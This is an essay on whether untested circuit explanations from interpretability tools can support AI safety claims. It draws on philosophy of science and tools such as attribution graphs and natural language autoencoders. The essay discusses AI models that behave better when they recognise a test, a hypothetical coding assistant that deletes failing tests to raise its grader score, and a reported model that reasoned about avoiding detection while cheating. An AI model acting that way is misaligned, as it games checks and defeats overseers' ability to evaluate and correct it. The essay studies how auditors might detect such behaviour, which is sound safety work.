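# Can Unconfirmed Circuit Explanations Support AI Safety Claims?

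## What a how-possibly explanation of a circuit is

A circuit explanation describes the internal steps by which a neural network turns a particular input into a particular output. Developers train a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well. They do not write the steps themselves, and nobody has a readable record of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover these steps. In this field, a *circuit* is a set of connected parts inside the network that carries out a particular computation. Researchers have published circuits for adding small numbers, forming acronyms and finishing rhymes.

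Someone deciding whether to release a model has a use for such explanations, because behavioural tests may not reveal why a model behaves as it does. Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack during testing. Training may have given it a general disposition to refuse such requests, or it may refuse because it represents the situation as a test. Both mechanisms would produce the same transcripts in testing, but they could produce very different ones after release. A true account of the model's internal steps would distinguish them. Developers have already begun to consult interpretability tools before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used a tool for reading internal states when it audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before deployment.

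Researchers draw many circuit explanations from a *replacement model*, a more readable network trained to imitate parts of the original, so an explanation drawn from it may not hold for the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which presents some of the best-known circuits, describes the findings from its replacement model as hypotheses about the original, which were then tested by experiment. Philosophers of science call an untested hypothesis of this kind a how-possibly explanation. It gives a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, without evidence that the mechanism actually does. A how-actually explanation has that evidence. The practical question is how much of it a circuit explanation needs before anyone rests a safety claim on it.

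### Where the distinction comes from

The phrase "how-possibly" comes from the philosophy of history, where it had a narrower meaning than it has now. William Dray's main example, in *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (1957), is a baseball broadcast. Radio listeners hear that a fielder has caught a ball high up against a fence that they know is twenty feet tall, which seems impossible. Then they learn that the fielder climbed a ladder to a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. This resolves the puzzle without showing that the catch had to happen or explaining the fielder's motives. Dray contrasts this with explaining why-necessarily, which shows that an event had to occur given the circumstances. A how-possibly explanation is complete once it rebuts the presumption that the event could not have occurred, and asking for sufficient conditions as well is asking a different question.

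The ladder, though, was really there, and the spectators saw it. Dray's explanations may be fully supported by evidence, but they don't show that the event had to happen. Some of what people learn from circuits fits this older sense quite well. Lindsey and colleagues remark that one might expect a network trained to predict the next word to improvise its rhymes. A detailed account of how such a network could choose the rhyme word before starting the line is enough to answer someone who thought that impossible, but it doesn't establish whether Claude does it that way.

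The current sense of "how-possibly explanation", in which the explanation lacks evidence, comes from philosophers of biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to finishing ones. In DNA replication, the double helix unwinds, the exposed bases bond with complementary bases, and after several more stages there are two helices. In a mechanism written as A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain the change, so an arrow with no known activity is a gap in the explanation. Descriptions of mechanisms, they write, show "how possibly, how plausibly, or how actually things work", and a description can make a phenomenon intelligible even if it is false.

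They give a good example of an intelligible falsehood. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that proteins form directly on DNA, with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, fitting into holes in the helix. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, because biochemical evidence tied protein formation to RNA. The bases around each hole would determine its shape and therefore which amino acid fitted, so the order of the bases would determine the order of amino acids in the protein. The scheme explained how this order could arise and agreed with the evidence of the time. Then biologists found that DNA sequences differ greatly between species, while the RNA in ribosomes, where most RNA was concentrated, hardly differs at all. Holes that similar could not sort amino acids into such different proteins. The real ordering depends on messenger RNA and on weak bonds between bases. The holes explained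 protein synthesis very well, so nobody could have discovered the error by studying the quality of the explanation.

### When a possible mechanism becomes an actual one

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) turned the remark about possibly, plausibly and actually into a scale. A "model" here is any representation of a system, such as an equation, a diagram or a computer simulation. Some models only reproduce a system's inputs and outputs. A how-possibly model also proposes parts and activities, but only as a loosely constrained conjecture, and whoever proposes it may have no idea whether the parts exist. How-plausibly models are more or less consistent with known constraints on the parts and their organisation. A how-actually model describes the real parts, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon. Craver observes that one can multiply with two sticks marked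 in logarithms, but most people do not multiply that way. Craver separates this scale from one that runs from a rough sketch of a mechanism to a complete description. An explanation of a network with billions of parameters can therefore be actual and still leave out a great deal.

Craver's extended example is the action potential, the electrical pulse by which neurons signal. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the pulse in the squid giant axon, including its shape, velocity, threshold and recovery period. In these equations the sodium current depends on a factor m³h. One physical interpretation of this factor is that three activating particles must be in position, each with probability m, and a blocking particle must be absent, with probability h. Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively had this interpretation in mind, but they insisted that the success of the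 equations was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism", since equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the electrical behaviour just as well. Biologists explained the pulse over the following decades by isolating the protein channels through which ions cross the membrane, sequencing them, recording from them one at a time and blocking them with drugs.

Those decades added evidence about parts, and Craver lists criteria for telling a real part from a useful fiction. A real part has a stable cluster of properties, and several independent techniques detect it. Experimenters can use it to change other things in the system. It exists under the conditions that the explanation is about, not only in a contrived laboratory state. Removing or altering it changes the behaviour being explained. Craver sets no threshold of evidence and calls the checklist preliminary. Still, it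 shows that new evidence about the parts can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one without any change to its diagram.

Craver also warns about filler terms. Words such as "encode", "represent" and "activate" can label a box or an arrow when nobody knows what activity they stand for, and people who forget that these words are placeholders have an illusion of understanding. Circuit diagrams use these words constantly. Craver also points out that two possible mechanisms can explain a neuron's ordinary pulses equally well but predict different behavior once an experimenter adds a toxin or clamps the voltage. This point bears more directly on release decisions, because a released model will also meet conditions that its testers never set up, and a safety team looks inside the model largely to learn what it will do then.

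Kaplan and Craver (2011) propose a mapping requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. A mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. A circuit diagram with a box marked "Texas" and an arrow from it to "Austin" therefore claims both that something in the network corresponds to the box and that it exerts the influence the arrow depicts, and the first claim could be true even if the second is false.

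Some philosophers think the requirement is too strict to apply to all explanations. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that one mathematical model explains neural behaviour without fitting the mechanist framework. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that interpretability researchers seek mechanistic explanations, but doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is uniquely the mechanism; which one matters most depends on the researcher's aim. This seems right, and it means that a circuit explanation need not be the only correct one to count as how-actually. But it does not help an untested circuit much. A release decision depends on how the network will behave when circumstances change, and a description at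 any level is useful for that only if changing the things it names changes the behaviour as predicted. Williams and colleagues also want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

### How researchers draw a circuit

The networks discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the network's internal state, or activation, at that position. Each layer revises the list by adding its contribution to a running total called the *residual stream*. Within a layer, *attention* moves information between token positions, and a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), a set of artificial neurons, processes the information at each position.

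*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses *features* as the parts of its diagrams. Features are components of the network's activity that are active only now and then and often stand for something a person can name, such as a city, a sentiment or an intention to say a given word. The paper doesn't use neurons because many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One suspected reason for this is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many of them.

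A *sparse autoencoder* is one tool for finding features. This auxiliary network represents an internal state as a combination of a few active items from a very large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the state from that combination. Each item in the dictionary is a feature. A sparse autoencoder shows what a state contains at one point in the network, but not how the network computes the next state from it. A *transcoder* models that computation for an MLP. It takes the MLP's input and is trained to produce the MLP's output, again with only a few features active at once, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP.

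Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x is the residual stream at some layer, the feature activations there are a = JumpReLU(Wx), where W is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate ŷ of an MLP's output y is the sum of the contributions from features at that layer and earlier ones. Training minimises the squared error ‖ŷ − y‖², summed over layers, plus a penalty that grows as more features become active.

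Neither term measures whether the original network computes y using anything like those features. The squared error depends only on the results at each layer. The penalty makes the features sparse, in the hope that a sparse and readable set will also be close to the network's own. Ameisen and colleagues chose the cross-layer design because it greatly simplifies the circuits, but it also allows a feature to produce in one step a result that the original network might build up over several layers.

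The replacement model is the original model with a transcoder in place of its MLPs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features. On a smaller 18-layer network, the replacement model with the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on only half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues limited the set to prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens do not inflate the figure.

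To study a single prompt, the researchers patch the imitation. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors it uses to normalise its states, and hold both fixed in the imitation. At each layer they then add an *error term*, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. The patched version, the *local replacement model*, gives exactly the original's output on that prompt because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues state that this agreement does not guarantee that the two networks use the same mechanism. They compare the patched version to a Taylor approximation, a simple curve that agrees with a complicated one near a chosen point and diverges from it further away. Hodgkin and Huxley were in a similar position in 1952, but here the match is weaker evidence still, because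 the construction guarantees it. The error terms have no interpretation of their own, though their size roughly indicates how much the features have left out.

An *attribution graph* is a map of the local replacement model at work on the prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

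A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target through the frozen network. Because attention is frozen, influences simply add: the weights of the edges running into a feature sum to the total input that sets the feature's activity. This tidy arithmetic holds for the local replacement model by design. In the original network, a change to one feature may also change where attention looks, and the sums no longer come out so neatly.

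Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning procedure removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers rely partly on judgement to simplify them further. They read the passages that activate each feature, label the feature, group features with related labels into "supernodes", and draw a simplified diagram of the groups. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why the network moved it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published case studies come from these successes.

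### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Claude might do something similar before it outputs a word. Alternatively, it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training, in which case it need not identify Texas as an intermediate step.

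The attribution graph for this prompt contains a group of features labelled "Texas" between "Dallas" and "say Austin". A second path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so it gives a reason to hypothesize, but does not confirm, that the original model also represents Texas as an intermediate step.

The researchers test the explanation with *interventions*, in which they change an internal state of the original model and check whether the effects match the explanation's predictions. They began by inhibiting one group of features at a time, forcing its activity to a negative multiple of its usual value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.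 When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital. These results match the graph's predictions. The researchers had fixed their labels and groupings before measuring anything, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

A further test, harder to pass by luck, is to replace the intermediate "Texas" with another state. If the answer depends on that intermediate, the model should then give the other state's capital. The researchers found features for California by running the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the Dallas prompt suggests California, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect that answer. Some other swaps, where the substitute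 was not a US state, needed a stronger intervention to change the output. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these substitutes may fit less naturally into the circuit.

Experimenters can use the Texas features to change other things in the model, and the features affect the answer, so they do well on two items of Craver's checklist. They do less well on detection by independent techniques, because researchers intervened on the same features that the transcoder supplied. Some of the agreement between the interventions and the graph is also automatic, because the method holds activity at set values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call the validation trivial in such cases and put most weight on changes in the model's output, which this artefact does not affect. A separate body of evidence addresses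 the contested question of how well such interventions establish *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes the steps the original model takes, beyond matching its outputs.

The experiments support a modest claim. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that on this prompt the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside shortcut reasoning. So Texas is on one of the routes to the answer. Whether the model takes the same route for other cities, or for the same question in other words, is again a hypothesis until someone tests it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples, but say they cannot guarantee it.

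### Natural language autoencoders

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces sentences instead of a diagram. It consists of two language models. A verbalizer receives one internal state of the target model and writes a short description of it, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small squared difference between the original state h and the rebuilt one, and the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the states. The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild a state must carry information about it, but the reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. Readability comes from preliminary training on text summaries and a penalty term. Some descriptions include invented details. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name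 a king whom the passage never mentions. An NLA describes a state at one layer and one token. It does not trace how the state arose or what the network does with it next, so its output is not a circuit explanation. It still raises the same question of confirmation, because a description such as "the model suspects that this is a test" is at first only an account of what the state could contain. Researchers can test such accounts with an intervention much like the California swap. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the NLA's description to be about a mouse, converted the old and new texts back into states, and shifted the model's internal state along the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

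### Three kinds of safety claim

People who use these tools for safety work want to make claims of quite different strength. A hypothetical coding assistant awaiting release can illustrate the three kinds that matter here.

A *red flag* is the claim that something found inside a model deserves investigation. For example, an auditor notices that the attribution graph for a routine programming task contains features labelled "being graded" that feed into the assistant's choice of what to write. The auditor asks for two days to investigate, which the company loses if the label turns out to be wrong.

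A *diagnosis* is the claim that a particular mechanism or objective causes a particular behaviour. The assistant sometimes deletes the tests that its code fails. The audit team reports that training gave the assistant an internal estimate of the grader's score, and that it deletes tests because this raises the estimate. Engineers will plan the repair around this report. If the deletions instead come from a batch of careless examples in the training data, the engineers will target the wrong cause when they retrain the assistant, and the deletions may well continue.

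An *all-clear* is the claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism of a given kind. An example is the claim, in a memo to the release committee, that the assistant has no mechanism that makes it behave better when it recognises a test. This claim covers every input the assistant will ever receive, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt and only the features that the transcoder happened to learn. Such a mechanism could be in the error terms or in the computation of attention patterns, and never appear in a graph as a feature that anyone could label. If the memo is wrong, the committee releases an assistant that has the mechanism, and nobody has a particular reason to keep looking for it.

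## The view that unconfirmed mechanisms give false assurance

A convincing but wrong explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation, because they act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If it doesn't, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that had no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

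Nobody can tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, because anyone who could judge that directly would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although no highlight reflects how the model reached its answer.

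Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies. They want measures of when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Someone who demands confirmation can therefore accept an incomplete circuit, provided somebody has tested the part the decision depends on.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) develop this worry into an argument about natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They start from the point that a description can pick out an internal state without correctly saying what the state does. Suppose an NLA describes a state as one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the state. The remark about softening bad news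 characterises the state by giving it a role in producing the output, and could be false even if the words are right. Šekrst and Geld compare the description to a witness's account that lets the police pick out a suspect but does not establish what the suspect did that night.

Their next premise is that the reconstruction score measures only how well an explanation identifies the state. If the remark about bad news added nothing to the reconstruction, the reconstructor rebuilds the state just as accurately without it. Replacing the remark with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as far as the new words shift the rebuilt state. An intervention could distinguish these versions, because suppressing the state should make the model blunter if the state does soften bad news.

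Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show mathematically how little the score depends on. Scale every state to length one, and let μ(z) be the average of the states that might have led the verbalizer to write the text z. The smallest expected squared error that any reconstructor can achieve from z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

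so only the average matters. Imagine four equally likely states that point north, south, east and west. A text that correctly places the state on the east–west line rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions did, so the error stays at 2 and the true statement earns nothing. In experiments on three open models, Lek and colleagues also found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

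One result seems to count against Šekrst and Geld. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from NLA descriptions, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, so the score does track truth to some extent. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, and that both results fit a score that measures closeness, since true claims about a text are usually the closest. The effect is also noisy. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a publicly released NLA with false alternatives, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time.

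Both experiments tested only claims about the input text. For claims about what a state is for, Šekrst and Geld rely on how the score is built, not on a measurement. Their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to such claims goes too far, since they concede elsewhere that a characterising clause can shift the reconstruction. If a state encodes a plan, a true description of the plan might well help to reconstruct the state. Their argument does show that an auditor cannot tell from a high score which clauses are true.

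### Hypotheses without an answer key

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would accept much of this. They suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses, then validating them with other, more resource-intensive methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound only for the cases that need it least. Researchers can check a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour by steering the model, drawing an attribution graph or searching the training data. For hidden objectives and strategic deception, they know the right answer only in a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and not in a production model. Without a test, the hypothesis remains unconfirmed, and its fluent wording makes it easy to mistake for a result.

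This objection confuses having an answer key with being able to test a particular hypothesis. An auditor needs an answer key to measure how often a tool is right, but can test a particular hypothesis without one. Suppose an auditor suspects that the coding assistant deletes failing tests because this raises its internal estimate of the grader's score. The auditor can suppress that estimate in the production model and count the deletions. If the assistant deletes tests just as often, that is evidence against the hypothesis, even though nobody knows the assistant's true objective. Šekrst and Geld's remedy relies on tests of this kind, so they cannot consistently hold that verification is impossible.

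The result of a successful test may still fit several descriptions of a model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers were penalised and shifted the model's internal state to match, after which the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured a latent belief. Šekrst and Geld answer that the state might instead represent the instructions, or a disposition towards a particular output, and that the edit would have the same effect in either case. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but it doesn't justify the word "belief". This matters a great deal for claims about deception, because whether a model is deceiving someone depends partly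 on what it believes.

### What an audit would have to add

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions, which they call independence, reference and stakes. Suppose the coding assistant is deleting a test, and an NLA describes the assistant's state at that moment as concerning failing tests and graders. The NLA also describes the model as deleting the test to raise its score.

*Reference* requires that a description be about the state, not merely caused by it. The state is only one cause of the NLA's sentence; others include the verbalizer's fixed prompt and the summaries, written by another model, that it first trained on. An audit would therefore record "failing tests and graders" and "to raise its score" in separate fields, to show that the reconstruction score supports only the first.

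*Independence* requires a check that could refute the explanation and that the verbalizer could not have learned to pass during training. Auditors would sample the characterising clauses, test their predictions by suppressing or steering the relevant states, and give credit in proportion to how many predictions come true. Šekrst and Geld suggest a way to do this that takes little effort. The auditor edits the clause about raising the score and passes both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt state stays the same, the reconstruction score never supported the clause, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If the state changes, the auditor steers the assistant along the difference and checks whether the assistant still deletes tests.

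A weakness of this shortcut is that the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer. In synthetic experiments where the true content was known, Dingeto found that pairs trained together develop private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depends on. With an independently trained reconstructor, reconstruction depended on 8–23% of coded claims, down from 53–89%, but still depended on true claims. Editing coded wording could steer the assistant in a direction largely unrelated to the words' meaning. An auditor who uses the shortcut should probably repeat it with a second reconstructor.

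*Stakes* requires more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. For exploration, separate fields and a published error rate may be enough. In an audit, a characterisation should pass an intervention check before it enters the record. Šekrst and Geld also want auditors to treat the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the probability that an uncheckable claim is wrong. They admit that nothing guarantees equal error rates on both kinds of claim, so this is more a cautious convention than a result.

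These conditions would help most with a diagnosis and little with an all-clear, because they govern the sentences an NLA produces, and an all-clear relies on the absence of certain sentences. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator might treat such an absence as exoneration, but their conditions don't specify how much searching would justify that conclusion.

### From descriptions to circuits

Part of the argument also applies to circuits. Šekrst and Geld point out that a replacement model can match the original's outputs in every test, and so count as faithful, even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the original. Feature labels raise a similar problem. Researchers often assess a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active, but this test cannot distinguish what the feature does from something that merely accompanies it. For example, a feature labelled "being graded"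 might respond to the formatting of benchmark questions.

The arrows in a circuit, unlike NLA descriptions, predict what will happen when someone changes a feature, which is why Šekrst and Geld use the Dallas experiment as their benchmark. The Texas and California features came from the transcoder, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the original computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. They conclude that the intervention is a partly independent check that reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Their objection therefore applies fully to a circuit that nobody has intervened on, and much less to one that has passed a test like this. Such tests take a lot of human effort for each prompt, so people are tempted to skip them.

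There is also evidence that a circuit drawn by accepted methods can depend heavily on who draws it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale varied seven analytic choices, using only settings from published implementations, and converted each resulting circuit into a documentation statement by a fixed rule. Even with the most influential choice standardised, the statement changed 59.4% of the time. It still changed 27.1% of the time when Mahale held circuit size fixed and left it out of the statement. The median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their combined parts. These results don't show which circuits are wrong, but someone who read only one filing couldn't tell that another competent analyst might have filed a different statement.

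### Declaring a model safer after a partial search

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that false confidence may be the field's most insidious risk. They imagine a team examining a model after safety fine-tuning. The team selects the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that causally contributes to deceptive behaviour, and concludes that the model is safer. But the team never examined features with harmless-looking descriptions, which can also influence deception.

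The team in this example did look for causal effects, so confirming its findings would not have prevented the mistake. It went wrong by relying on plausible labels to decide which features to leave out, then drawing a conclusion about the whole model from those that remained. In a simpler case from Barez and colleagues, an analysis covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%. Both cases are invented, so they illustrate possible mistakes without showing how often teams make them.

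Barez and colleagues list several inferences that can produce such mistakes. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct a state accurately using a different algorithm from the model's. A circuit that is sufficient on the test examples may miss edge cases or redundant pathways. A feature with a coherent meaning may have no causal effect on what the model does next. Careful work can also be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family that includes modular addition. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. Wu and colleagues then showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that covers them.

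Barez and colleagues propose that the team state how much of the model its analysis covered and word its claim accordingly. The team should report that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. They also want behavioural and adversarial tests alongside the mechanistic analysis. More careful wording makes the team's statement true, but the release committee may learn much less than it hoped.

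### Grading the evidence for a circuit

The dispute over group operations also motivates *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). The first two explanations had both passed peer review, and an outsider could not have told which to trust. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines for auditing such claims, and they offer a sample checklist for claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. A language model reads the written explanation, treating unclear evidence as missing. It checks for evidence that the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, that it holds up on new data, that interventions support it, and that the method does not find equally good circuits in a null baseline such as a randomised network.

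In an example from Lan and colleagues, a toy explanation of how a network identifies which person in a sentence receives something passes eight of ten checks. It fails the other two because it doesn't include results from several random starting points or show what happens when equally good parts tie during pruning. The circuit might therefore be one of several equally plausible ones. Lan and colleagues also sketch a system that would estimate how close a circuit is to minimal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and convert the estimate into a letter grade.

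Such a checklist records whether an explanation reports a test, but not whether the test was any good. In another of their examples, an imaginary study claims to have found the components a model uses to recognise heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The auditors rerun the interventions with new random seeds and get similar results. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure the difference between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have a negligible or even negative effect. The study's central claim was therefore unsupported, even though the study had intervened on the model. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want the checklist to be only one part of an evaluation.

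### Using an explanation and reporting it

Šekrst and Geld accept NLAs as generators of hypotheses and acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support their case studies with other methods. They object when people skip the check because an explanation already reads like a finding. For example, the opening of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, says that NLAs "revealed" that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. A reader would take this as an observation rather than a hypothesis. The technical paper says only that the explanations "suggest" such reasoning, and the announcement says further down that NLA explanations can be wrong and that Anthropic tries to corroborate them "before fully trusting them".

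Unconfirmed explanations can still lead to mistakes when nobody reports them as findings. The team with 1,000 features went wrong before it wrote anything down, when it used the labels to decide which features to skip. Engineers make a similar mistake when they choose a repair based on an untested diagnosis, even if they never publish it. Whether an explanation leads people to look further or stop looking matters more than whether they report it. An auditor who investigates a feature wrongly labelled "being graded" will probably discover the error, but if the auditor skips a feature because its label sounds harmless, nothing later in the audit is likely to reveal a mistake in that label.

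The case for confirmation is therefore strongest for steps that end an inquiry, such as ruling out a component, settling on a cause or approving a release. It is much weaker for raising red flags. Red flags still take up auditors' limited time, and a misleading hypothesis can draw them away from the real problem. How much harm this does depends on how often the hypotheses are right, which Šekrst and Geld do not say.

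## The view that possible mechanisms are useful as hypotheses and red flags

An investigator can learn where to look from an explanation that later turns out to be false. People who defend unconfirmed explanations on this ground can agree that a fluent description is no substitute for a test. They still want auditors to act on untested explanations, but only by investigating further. Some of their arguments come from philosophers who think how-possibly explanations have a value of their own, and others from researchers who used NLAs to find out why a model was misbehaving.

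### What a claim of possibility establishes

On Craver's scale, a how-possibly model is one that still lacks the evidence a how-actually model has. Verreault-Julien (2019), in *Understanding With Models*, argues that the two kinds of explanation are different claims. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", where q explains p. A how-possibly explanation has the form

◇(p because q),

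where ◇ means "it is possible that". This weaker claim can be true even when q is not the actual cause of p, and people can have good evidence for it without any evidence that q is the actual cause.

One of Verreault-Julien's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, describes its rules. Two types of actor occupy a grid, and an actor moves to the nearest empty space if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves the grid is segregated, even though an actor stays put when, say, 60% of its neighbours are of the other type. So mild individual preferences could segregate a city even without racist institutions. Verreault-Julien notes that someone can be right about this possibility without evidence that it happened in any real city, or even with evidence that a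 real city's segregation had a different cause.

How useful such a claim is depends on the kind of possibility. Very little is logically impossible. Rudyard Kipling's story that the camel got its hump by saying "Humph!" has the form of an explanation, and Verreault-Julien wants to exclude such stories by using a stricter sense of "possible", usually causal possibility. The weaker senses are especially uninformative for neural networks. *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) discusses the mathematical proof that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate practically any function, so it is rarely news that some network could work in a given way. An auditor wants to know whether the coding assistant, with its trained weights, could be deleting tests because of an internal estimate of the grader's score.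 An attribution graph offers some support for this possibility, because the transcoder learned its features from the assistant's own activity. Learning that the mechanism is impossible would be just as useful, because the auditor could then rule it out.

If "possible" means only that an explanation hasn't been ruled out, people who know less will have more possible explanations. In early 2021, some people developed unusual blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. A haematologist said the cause might be the vaccine's viral vector, an additive or something in the production process. A layperson could have ruled out fewer explanations and so would have had a longer list, but nobody would think that list more valuable.

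For an auditor, Verreault-Julien's most useful answer is that some possible explanations are more worth pursuing than others, even when the evidence cannot yet decide between them. Researchers do not fully understand how AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, reaches its predictions. Still, one team used its prediction for the coronavirus protein Nsp2 to guide and check their microscopy. They obtained a complete structure, which suggested possible reasons why some variants were more virulent. Verreault-Julien infers that AlphaFold's results are worth pursuing from scientists' interest in them and the costly experiments they run to follow them up. But scientists can also be enthusiastic about a bad lead. A better reason is that AlphaFold had beaten competing methods by a wide margin in a biennial test of structure prediction. A tool that reads internal states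 would need a comparable record before its suggestions deserved the same trust.

### Starting points for experiments

Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to explain. Her example is Deep Patient, a neural network that predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests did not help identify patients at risk. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. A pattern it has learned might therefore not be a cause of disease, but it still gives researchers a hypothesis to test in clinical trials or long-term studies.

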